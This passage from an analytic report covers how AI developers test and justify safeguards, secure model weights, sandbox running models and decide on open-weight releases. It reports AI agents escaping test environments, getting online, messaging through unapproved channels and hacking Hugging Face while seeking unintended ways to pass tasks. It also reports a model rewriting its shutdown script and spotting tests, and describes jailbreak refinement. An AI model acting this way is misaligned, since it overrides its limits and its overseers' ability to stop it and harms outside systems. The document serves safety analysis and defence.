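None of these results shows by itself that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers need an argument that connects the tests to the risk, such as the one in Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards. The report describes the attackers of concern and the planned protections, then analyses how well the protections work, including how quickly the company can respond to a new jailbreak. It ends with a judgement on whether the protections together are sufficient.

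A safety case arranges such material more strictly. It divides one main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so that a critic can identify which step is weak. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. The table simplifies the most important supporting claims and gives examples of what could undermine each one after release.

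| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices following one known route to harm could push the risk too high | Experts' assessment of tests of the model's abilities | New tools make the model useful to experts or open another route |
| The test requests resemble those of real attackers | Experts' judgement | Attackers divide the work differently or ask for other things |
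| The tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use | Comparison of the two set-ups | Some traffic bypasses the filters |
| Red-teamers are better at evasion than novices | Hiring, pay and resources of the red team | Skilled attackers give or sell novices a ready-made jailbreak |
| The developer can correct a failure within a month | Written policies and a simulated failure | Attackers finish sooner, or no repair works |
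| The safeguards stay in place | The developer's commitments, and no outsider likely to remove them | Someone steals the weights |

Much of the evidence that safeguards are strong enough depends on a good red team. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to pay the team's members well for success and give them at least the resources a novice would have. Members should own no shares in the company, since an owner might prefer the safeguards to pass. The developer also shouldn't train the safeguards specially on the red team's attacks, because the test would then measure how well the safeguards recognise those particular attacks.

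Account bans need a separate test because banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer lets them continue and tells them when they would have been banned. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results. Resold access would make this estimate unreliable because a reseller can supply new accounts to many customers at once.

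The gap that The Next Web described in Anthropic's biology filters is a real example of a failed supporting claim. Any argument that relied on the classifiers' test results was wrong about the contractors' conversations from the first day, however good the tests were.

Safety cases for frontier AI are still far less rigorous than those in older industries. OpenAI, writing about safety cases for training, calls them an aspiration and doubts that they can soon match those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers have only begun to explore structured ways of turning safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk. A weak safety case can still be useful because the developer has to write down assumptions that others can challenge.

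### Where evidence about safeguards is thin

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the research institute GovAI, divides current safeguards into five kinds: filtering the training data, further training (such as teaching the model to refuse harmful requests), monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. The effects of some are easier to measure than those of others.

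Data filtering is promising because a model that never learned a dangerous subject can reveal less about it. But to measure the effect of filtering directly, a developer has to train one model with the dangerous material and another without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. A developer will rarely repeat them at full scale.

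Refusals are much easier to test, since anyone with an account can try to get past them. Much of the evidence is discouraging because testers have repeatedly found ways around them. Classifiers that read requests and answers, which count as monitoring in this scheme, have unusually good evidence behind them from bounties and long red-teaming exercises. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns biological and chemical weapons, so it may not apply to cyberattacks, where harmless and harmful requests look more alike.

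There is much less evidence on how well monitoring works when it looks back over weeks of activity, because a company doesn't know how much misuse it missed. It could estimate its detection rate by having a red team run, say, 100 realistic misuse campaigns from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the monitoring staff, then recording how many they caught and how long it took. Evidence on access control is also limited, because developers publish little about stolen or resold accounts.

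Evaluations before release inform decisions about when to release a model and which safeguards to use, though they don't stop attackers directly. A weak evaluation can make every other safeguard look better than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the lack of evidence on how safeguards perform across real uses as a key challenge for policymakers. It adds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

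### Who should judge

Developers carry out most of these tests themselves. They know their systems best and can test a filter every day, but they also want to release the model. A company can choose an easy set of attacks or stop testing once the result looks good, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. Anthropic guarded against this in its comparison by publishing its goal months in advance. But the goal left Anthropic to decide whether its findings met the vague standard of being "more substantial in aggregate".

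Outside testers find problems that companies miss, and good access helps them. In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart), Anthropic explains that it gave government testers its classifiers' scores, which an ordinary attacker would not see. The scores let testers refine an attack that had nearly worked, so they could find weaknesses sooner than most attackers would. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from GovAI, that embedded assessments allow deeper scrutiny of risks that depend on a company's internal systems. One example is offline monitoring, which FAR.AI could not measure by sending requests from outside.

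This kind of access is largely voluntary. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, did not use its power to request a review of the August 2026 report (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that regulation lacks both legal powers to get access to models and independent verification of safety claims. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that the law require government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by the company and independent assessors.

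Mandatory testing by government teams could delay a harmless model or an urgent repair, because the teams are small and companies would have to wait for them. The teams also can't publish working jailbreaks, so the public has to trust their summary instead of the company's. But an outside body doesn't need to run every test. It could choose the harmful requests and the pass mark, keep some requests secret so that nobody can train on them, and repeat a sample of the company's tests. The company could still test its filters every day, but it would no longer decide alone whether they were good enough.

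## How containment of weights and running models differs

Containment keeps people and software from copying or altering a model's weights, and it limits what a running model can reach. Red teams and bug bounties attack a model through the developer's own service, but someone who steals the weights doesn't have to get past that service's filters, and neither does a model that breaks out of a test environment.

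Developers have not always addressed the containment of weights and of running models together. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the word "containment" and covered the danger that a model might copy its own weights out of the company. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of the 2024 version, objects that the new text covered only security and left out models that copy themselves.

### Protecting the weights

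A model's weights are files, and every extra copy gives a thief another target, so a developer can start by keeping them in as few places as possible. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers' own machines and laptops sometimes still hold weights, though the speaker expects developers to confine the weights to data centres.

The developer then limits who and what can read the files. The servers that run the model must load the weights, but very few employees need to read them. A researcher can query a model without permission to open its weights. Application allow-listing hinders an intruder who gets onto a server, because the server blocks unapproved programs, including any meant to copy the weights.

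Controls on outgoing data take advantage of the large size of weight files. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the servers holding them can send out at most 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy everything, which gives the developer time to notice. OpenAI lists controls on outgoing traffic among its basic defences, along with access controls, monitoring and insider-risk programmes.

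Insider-threat programmes deal with people who already have permission. A developer can, for example, require two people to approve any transfer of weights and search its logs for odd behaviour. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats. These threats include concerning behaviour by insiders, among whom the company counts its own AI systems.

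None of this protects what the staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain a company's research insights. A person can pass on some of these insights in a brief conversation or pick them up from a glance at a screen. A rival with enough computing power could use them to train a comparable model, and the original developer's filters would not apply to it.

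### RAND's five security levels

The standard way to describe how well a developer guards its weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers identified 38 ways to attack the weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. They then defined five security levels and proposed preliminary measures for reaching each one. The examples in the table are invented.

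| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist who spends a weekend trying leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A lone hacker who comes across an unpatched server |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A ransomware gang, or an engineer who agrees to sell a copy |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their ordinary operations | An intelligence agency with many other targets |
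| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations | The same agency after its government has made these weights a top priority |

Campos and colleagues prefer a continuous measure of containment, but where none exists they accept security levels as a key control indicator, provided outsiders audit them. A continuous measure is hard to find because thefts are rare and may go unnoticed. A developer can count jailbroken interactions each month, but a count of stolen weights would probably stay at zero until it was too late to contain them.

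A security level can also fall without any change in the defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have fewer resources. A criminal gang with a model as good at hacking as Astra might manage what only a state could do in 2024, so an audit from that year could now overstate a developer's protection.

### Confining a running model

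During training and testing, current models run code, open files and use other software, often for hours. Developers run these actions in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with few permissions, so that a model can edit a presentation or test a program without affecting the developer's other machines.

OpenAI now puts three barriers around its research models, according to 日本時事新聞. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the work from the physical computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI said in August that it tries to arrange its controls so that an attacker who takes over one task or supporting service still can't reach the internet. It therefore removed potentially vulnerable services that many tasks shared. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when its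 current task doesn't need them.

Cutting the network connection makes research harder. A programming task may require downloading software packages, and a research task may require searching the web. The developer has to supply substitutes inside the closed environment, and each one adds software in which a model might find a flaw.

OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the models' findings under escaping from hardened virtual machines, reaching the internet by new paths, and communicating between isolated tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company did not claim its environments were impossible to breach.

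A developer also needs a way to stop a model that escapes containment. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails, so a model could not keep running by disabling it.

A large group of agents can do a lot even in 35 seconds. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent in a group that size took one action every ten seconds, the group would take 35,000 actions before the stop took effect, and nine million in two and a half hours.

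OpenAI took roughly two and a half hours to stop an agent that got online on 20 September. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that the agent used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so staff ended it by hand.

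Detection was fairly quick, and nearly all the delay came afterwards. A time limit that starts when someone decides to stop a model doesn't cover the time it takes to decide. OpenAI has also tried to remove that delay with a system that now automatically pauses the work if a frontier research model reaches the internet.

### Containment and deployment safeguards compared

| | Deployment safeguards | Containment of weights | Containment of running models |
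|---|---|---|---|
| What they protect | The public, from harm through the developer's service | The weights, from copying or alteration | Computers and networks outside the model's environment |
| From whom | Users who misuse the model, and the model's own errors | Thieves, spies, insiders and AI agents | The model itself |
| Where the control sits | Accounts, requests, answers and the model's training | Storage, staff permissions and data centres | Sandboxes, network boundaries and permissions |
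| When it must start | Before users get access | Before training produces weights worth stealing | Before the model first runs code or uses tools |
| Suitable indicator | Jailbroken interactions per month; expert hours per universal jailbreak | Security level, confirmed by an outside audit | Escapes found by red teams; time from escape to shutdown |
| How failure shows | Flagged conversations, bug reports, jailbreaks shared online | Perhaps not until the copy turns up elsewhere | Unexpected connections, or a complaint from the victim |
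| Whether the developer can undo it | Often, though attackers keep the answers they already have | No | It can stop the model, but not reverse damage done outside |

A developer can patch a jailbreak and close the accounts that used it, but it can't recall copied weights, which can be run without the service's filters. A safeguard that works 99% of the time may therefore be adequate for a chatbot but poor for the system that stores the weights, where one failure is enough to lose control of them.

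Large models are somewhat easier to contain after a theft. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observes that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests have a better chance of working. Such requests would do little against a foreign state or a criminal with private hardware, and they would become less useful as the cost of running the model fell.

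### Anthropic's 2025 decision about insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, the same month the company activated its ASL-3 protections. It amended a footnote about which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. According to Anthropic, the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard no longer covered a skilled engineer who stole the weights for money, with no state involved. ASL-3 therefore requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

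The timing is a reason for suspicion, since a company can more easily meet a requirement it has just narrowed. But Anthropic also argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. Few of them would have the skill and persistence to make a known biological weapon, so the risk depended heavily on how many people could try.

An insider's theft also doesn't give the public access unless the thief shares the copy. An intelligence agency would probably keep the weights to itself, and a criminal might sell them to a few buyers. This strengthens Anthropic's argument as it applies to amateur misuse, though the buyers might be dangerous.

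A rough calculation shows when the argument holds. Let k be the number of universal jailbreaks that become public each year and d the number of days each one works. The public then has

k × d

days of unguarded access a year. For theft, let t be the yearly chance that a sophisticated insider takes the weights, q the chance that the copy becomes public, and Y the number of years it stays more dangerous than anything people can already download. Each year of operation then adds an expected

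t × q × Y × 365

days of unguarded access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four jailbreaks a year each work for five days, giving the public 20 days of access. If t is 1%, q is 20% and Y is three years, theft adds 2.2 expected days. In this example, jailbreaks are about nine times as important, which supports Anthropic's decision to concentrate on them.

If filters improve enough to allow only one jailbreak a year, and it works for two days, theft becomes slightly more important than jailbreaks. FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 suggest that filters may have improved about this much since 2025. If they have, a decision based on weaker filters should be reconsidered.

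Counting days of access also understates the harm from theft, because the 2.2 expected days represent a 0.2% chance of three uninterrupted years. The hypothetical attacker described earlier needs 60 answers and can use two a day. A five-day jailbreak yields ten, and even finding all four jailbreaks in time would yield only 40 in a year. A published copy yields all 60 within a month. But a faster attacker might collect all 60 in one afternoon, so the size of this effect depends on how people would work in practice.

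Insiders can also do damage without stealing anything. Anthropic accidentally switched off its biology filters for contractors, but a malicious employee with the right permissions might do something similar on purpose.

The argument justifies putting jailbreaks first in 2025, but it is a less convincing reason to exclude sophisticated insiders altogether. Jailbreaks and weight theft both add to the same total risk, and theft cannot be reversed. A better standard might have kept these insiders in scope with a modest requirement, such as two-person approval for moving weights.

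Anthropic's more recent recommendations for the industry cover these insiders only at a much higher threshold. Once AI automates or dramatically accelerates research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with "maximal levels of access", up to the chief executive, could not use it to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached this threshold. It has not promised to satisfy the recommendation unilaterally, though its plans include the logging described above and "moonshot" security research.

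### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, while looking for ways to pass the test, got around the controls meant to keep them offline, exchanged messages through unapproved channels, and broke into outside systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

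Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

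No safeguard on the public service could have prevented this. There was no customer to vet or account to close, and a request filter would have been checking a hacking exercise set by OpenAI's own staff. Even perfect scores on jailbreak tests would have made no difference, because the staff had deliberately relaxed the model's refusals.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A model that accepted its limits would have stayed inside even a poorly secured environment, but training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by methods their developers did not intend. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board, which suggests that models with no legitimate way to succeed were especially likely to look for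 another way.

OpenAI also had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed the unauthorised messages and some forbidden internet access. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. After an outage in early July, engineers repaired the affected service and restarted the tests without realising how far the agents had got. A containment system can therefore produce the right warning and still fail because nobody who sees it has all the relevant information.

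OpenAI has since made changes to each of these weak points. It now requires stronger isolation and less internet access for research models, monitors them more widely, and trains for aligned behaviour at more stages. It also quarantined the weights of the research model and tightened access to weights generally. It paused some training while it made these changes.

Containment of weights and containment of running models can fail together. An AI agent with administrator rights on a company's servers is in much the same position as a dishonest engineer, and may be able to reach its own weights or those of other models. A developer that rates its weight security only against human attackers could overlook an agent already inside its network.

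Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments. The incidents may differ widely in seriousness, but the alleged number suggests that the July intrusion was not isolated.

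### Which controls lead at each stage

The table lists the main controls and what the model can reach at each of the three stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, as 日本時事新聞 reports them.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Controls that lead |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
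| External use | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Isolation is the main safeguard during research because the model may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage. Researchers also sometimes run models in larger groups than customers do, and training involves too many actions for people to check one by one.

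Isolation becomes much less practical when employees start using the model for ordinary work, because a coding assistant needs access to the company's code to be much help. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk, since the model's actions can now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before allowing this move, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions to see what the new model would do. It also installs the same classifiers against biological and cyber misuse that the public release will have, and it keeps monitoring the model once staff are using it.

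Some external users want to use the model to do harm, so trusted access also becomes relevant. OpenAI counts both Daybreak and Rosalind, its vetted-access model for the life sciences, among the measures that keep dangerous abilities away from attackers.

Moving a model from research to internal use is probably the hardest of these steps to get right. Before the move, a mistake about the model's alignment matters less because containment may still prevent harm. Afterwards, the developer relies on predictions from tests whose environment differs from real use, and the model might notice the difference. The developer could reduce the risk by expanding access gradually, for example by letting the model read source code for a month before it can change any.

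Other controls do not replace protection of the weights in this way. Someone can steal the weights at any stage, and more servers and staff handle the files after release. If anything, the defences have to grow as the model becomes more widely used.

### Why SL5 needs help from a state

SL5 assumes an attacker with a state's resources and with expertise years ahead of anything public. A company cannot easily defend against a technique it has never heard of, but an intelligence agency may know of the technique or even use it. Unlike companies, states can also use secret information to investigate job applicants' foreign ties, or threaten to retaliate against another government. This is why RAND, whose report describes SL5 as not currently possible, expects developers to need help from the national security community.

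Time is another obstacle, because parts of an SL5 facility, such as the building, hardware and trained staff, need planning years ahead. Nevo, who led the RAND study, therefore proposes a national sprint towards SL5. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models reached the later thresholds.

If a framework requires SL5 for some level of ability, a company that keeps its word can't build a model with that ability until a government steps in. That may be the right result for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it gives the company a strong incentive to raise the threshold or ask for less security as it gets close to building one. Because of that incentive, the requirement is useful only if someone will enforce the halt.

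Anthropic currently recommends security only up to roughly SL4, even for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the defences should match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If the states capable of SL5 operations accepted and kept to such a regime, SL4 might be enough. Without one, SL4 leaves a serious gap, because a model that speeds up research across the board would be a top priority for a government to steal.

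The long lead time also affects what should trigger the work. Suppose an SL5 facility takes three years to build. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues estimate, the length of software task that models can complete would double ten times in those years, roughly a thousandfold increase. A developer that waited for a capability test before starting construction would finish far too late. Filters can be updated much faster, and Anthropic could retrain Fable's biology classifier within about two months of release. So while developers can base deployment safeguards on measured abilities, they have to base the heaviest containment on forecasts, perhaps starting construction when they order the data centre in which they will train the model.

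A drawback of state help is that officials who protect the weights may gain influence over who can use the model and for what. A government could limit that influence by providing advice, threat intelligence and staff vetting without taking custody of the weights. However, its engineers would find it hard to confirm that the storage was secure without some of the access that SL5 restricts.

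## Open-weight releases and use inside the company

The usual pairing of deployment safeguards with containment assumes that a developer keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service. A developer that publishes the weights gives up containment and most of its deployment safeguards. When a developer uses a new model internally, it keeps control of the weights, but its staff and automated agents often work with fewer filters than the public will have and far more access to the company's systems.

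| Safeguard | Public service | Published weights | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of users | Developer can vet or ban them | Anyone can download the model | Employees, contractors and the company's own agents |
| Refusals | Users can try to get round them | Users can train them away | Staff sometimes reduce them for tests |
| Filters | Developer runs them | Only if whoever runs the model adds them | Developer can run them but may exempt staff |
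| Monitoring | Developer keeps logs, within privacy limits | None by the developer | Developer can log everything |
| Withdrawal | Possible | Impossible | Possible |

### What remains after a download

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how much protection is lost when people run a released model without the safeguards on its developer's servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, paid for the study but had no say in the tests or findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without external guardrails, such as the filters a developer runs around a hosted model. The guardrails raised its robustness to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would let people shut it down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 12% of relevant cases with guardrails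 and 40% without. The model often showed signs of recognising such tests, so these two percentages may not hold in real use.

Concordia AI ran its tests through an API, so even the results without guardrails reflect any refusals DeepSeek had trained into the model. Someone with the weights can remove those refusals too, which Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls "trivial". Some open models barely refuse even when unmodified. NIST, the US standards agency, reports on joint American and British government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

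The earlier worked example shows how much this matters. With 50 serious attempts a year and a tolerance of 0.01 catastrophes a year, a model that added u = 0.002 to each attempt's chance of success needed safeguards that stopped 90% of attempts. If the weights are public and no filter applies, b is zero, and the condition becomes

u ≤ T / A = 0.01 / 50 = 0.0002.

The developer could publish a model's weights only if the model gave attackers at most a tenth as much help as one it could offer behind filters. Even that limit may be too high, because more people may attempt attacks once they can run a model on their own machines. The developer must therefore either make the model itself less useful to attackers or keep the weights private.

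### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to make the model less useful to attackers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal lowered the new model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above K3's 33%.

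The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only about a sixth. If u were proportional to the test score, which is a crude assumption, Moonshot would have achieved about as much as a filter that stops one attempt in ten.

The way Moonshot built the model may explain why the effect was so small. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with most of the changes in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Moonshot greatly increased reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, across hundreds of types of task. Exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing one, so practice at ordinary programming probably improved the model's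 hacking too. If Moonshot removed material only from post-training, the model also kept whatever it had learned about hacking before that stage.

K3 may have been an accidental test of leaving hacking out of a model's training data. It did much better on general tests than on hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have included little about hacking. If this explanation is right, the gap in K3's abilities disappeared in the next round of training, even though Moonshot was trying to limit the new model's hacking ability.

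Removal of dangerous knowledge seems to last longer when a developer does it before first training a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to exclude material related to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times better than models protected by existing post-training methods. Filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or by a search tool.

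This is the best evidence that data removal can protect an open model, but it may not apply to K3.1 Pro. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may work out more from the text that remains. Hacking also depends less on rare facts than making a biological virus does, because the model can read the target's code and try different attacks until one works. Data removal therefore looks more promising for keeping specialist knowledge of weapons from novices than for limiting a strong programming model's ability to hack.

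A developer can check how easily others could restore a dangerous ability by trying to restore it before release. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models by training them to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even then, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. For K3.1 Pro, the 90.5% score already gives a rough idea of what someone might achieve by restoring the missing material.

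### DeepSeek's tiers for publishing weights

DeepSeek's new policy concerns whether to publish a model's weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes in detail the 12-page summary that the company released on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

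刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, so the company assesses open release separately from its website and API. When it tests a model it might publish, it leaves those filters out. A model that passes for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for download.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models available only through controlled services. It uses this comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

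| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; consideration of a phased release; approval by the ethics committee |
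| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, notes that DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each risk area and does not use overall rankings. A model with an average overall score could still be one of the best at hacking.

The red lines are levels of risk that a release must not reach, so they serve much the same purpose as a risk tolerance. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the red line were 0.01 catastrophes a year and the remaining risk 0.002, the margin would be fivefold, and it would disappear if better tools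 or further training made the model five times as useful to attackers. The developer of a hosted model could notice this and tighten the filters, but the margin for a published model has to last as long as people find the model useful.

Requiring a margin is therefore sensible, but DeepSeek does not say how large it must be. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. The model card accompanying each release will list the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for releasing the model. Outsiders will be able to see that DeepSeek found a margin, but perhaps not how large it was.

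DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal, product and model development, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This gives evaluators some protection from pressure to meet a release deadline, though people with an interest in the release still sit on the committee that approves it.

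If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot's experience suggests that removal may not be enough when the dangerous ability is hacking.

### When the threshold moves with the competition

DeepSeek's L1 threshold rises whenever any company publishes the weights of a stronger model. If Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on a hacking test, were the strongest open model at hacking, a new DeepSeek model that scored 80% on the same test would be L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro's weights private, the same DeepSeek model might have been L2 or even L3.

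A good argument for this design is that an attacker who can already download K3.1 Pro gains little from a slightly weaker new model. Withholding the new model would therefore deprive honest users of it and protect almost nobody. The argument fails if the new model is much cheaper to run or helps with a kind of attack the test doesn't cover.

Small steps can also add up. If ten open models in succession each added 0.0002 to an attempt's chance of success, each step would just satisfy the condition above. Together they would cause an expected 0.1 catastrophes a year, ten times the tolerance. DeepSeek would place a model that goes beyond the strongest open one in L2 or L3, and it includes cumulative as well as marginal contributions in its risk estimates. It could therefore catch the problem in its red-line analysis if it measured the total and not just the latest step. But DeepSeek can't make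 its competitors do the same, and once one of them has published a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model may be L1 again.

Concordia AI's results would apparently put DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at L1 throughout, because its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open models in every area tested. Yet jailbreaks that adapted to its answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points. Concordia AI warns that a less capable model does not necessarily pose less risk in use. This is especially true of hosted models, since a strong model with good filters may help attackers less than a weak one without them. For published weights, DeepSeek has good reason to base the tiers mainly on ability, because attackers can remove the filters and refusals from strong and weak models alike.

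DeepSeek's phased release for L2 models could give outsiders time to find problems before the release becomes irreversible. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service first and promised the weights by 4 November, eleven days after its announcement. Before releasing the weights, a developer can see how people misuse the model and still decide to withhold them. Eleven days leaves little time for that, and outsiders can't test how easily further training would restore the missing abilities until they have the weights.

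### The case for and against open release

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Open weights also let a hospital or government keep its data on its own machines. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model using only an API, so outsiders don't always need the weights to examine a model. But researchers do need them to study a model's internal workings or retrain it.

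Access is a stronger argument for open weights in cybersecurity, where many honest users have trouble getting the best closed models. Volunteers who can't get into OpenAI's Daybreak Red, for example, can still download an open model and use it to look for flaws. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

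Papadatos, a SaferAI researcher who helped develop the risk framework of Campos and colleagues, calls this overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Some of the attackers that Britain's NCSC observed in late 2026 used cheap open models against familiar weaknesses, which supports his point.

Companies that can download a good open model depend less on a few American suppliers, which may lower prices and make it harder for a handful of firms to decide who can use AI. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, point out that widespread adoption of Chinese open models may also create new kinds of reliance. A user who has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can keep running that model whatever the company does next, but still relies on DeepSeek or a competitor for a better one.

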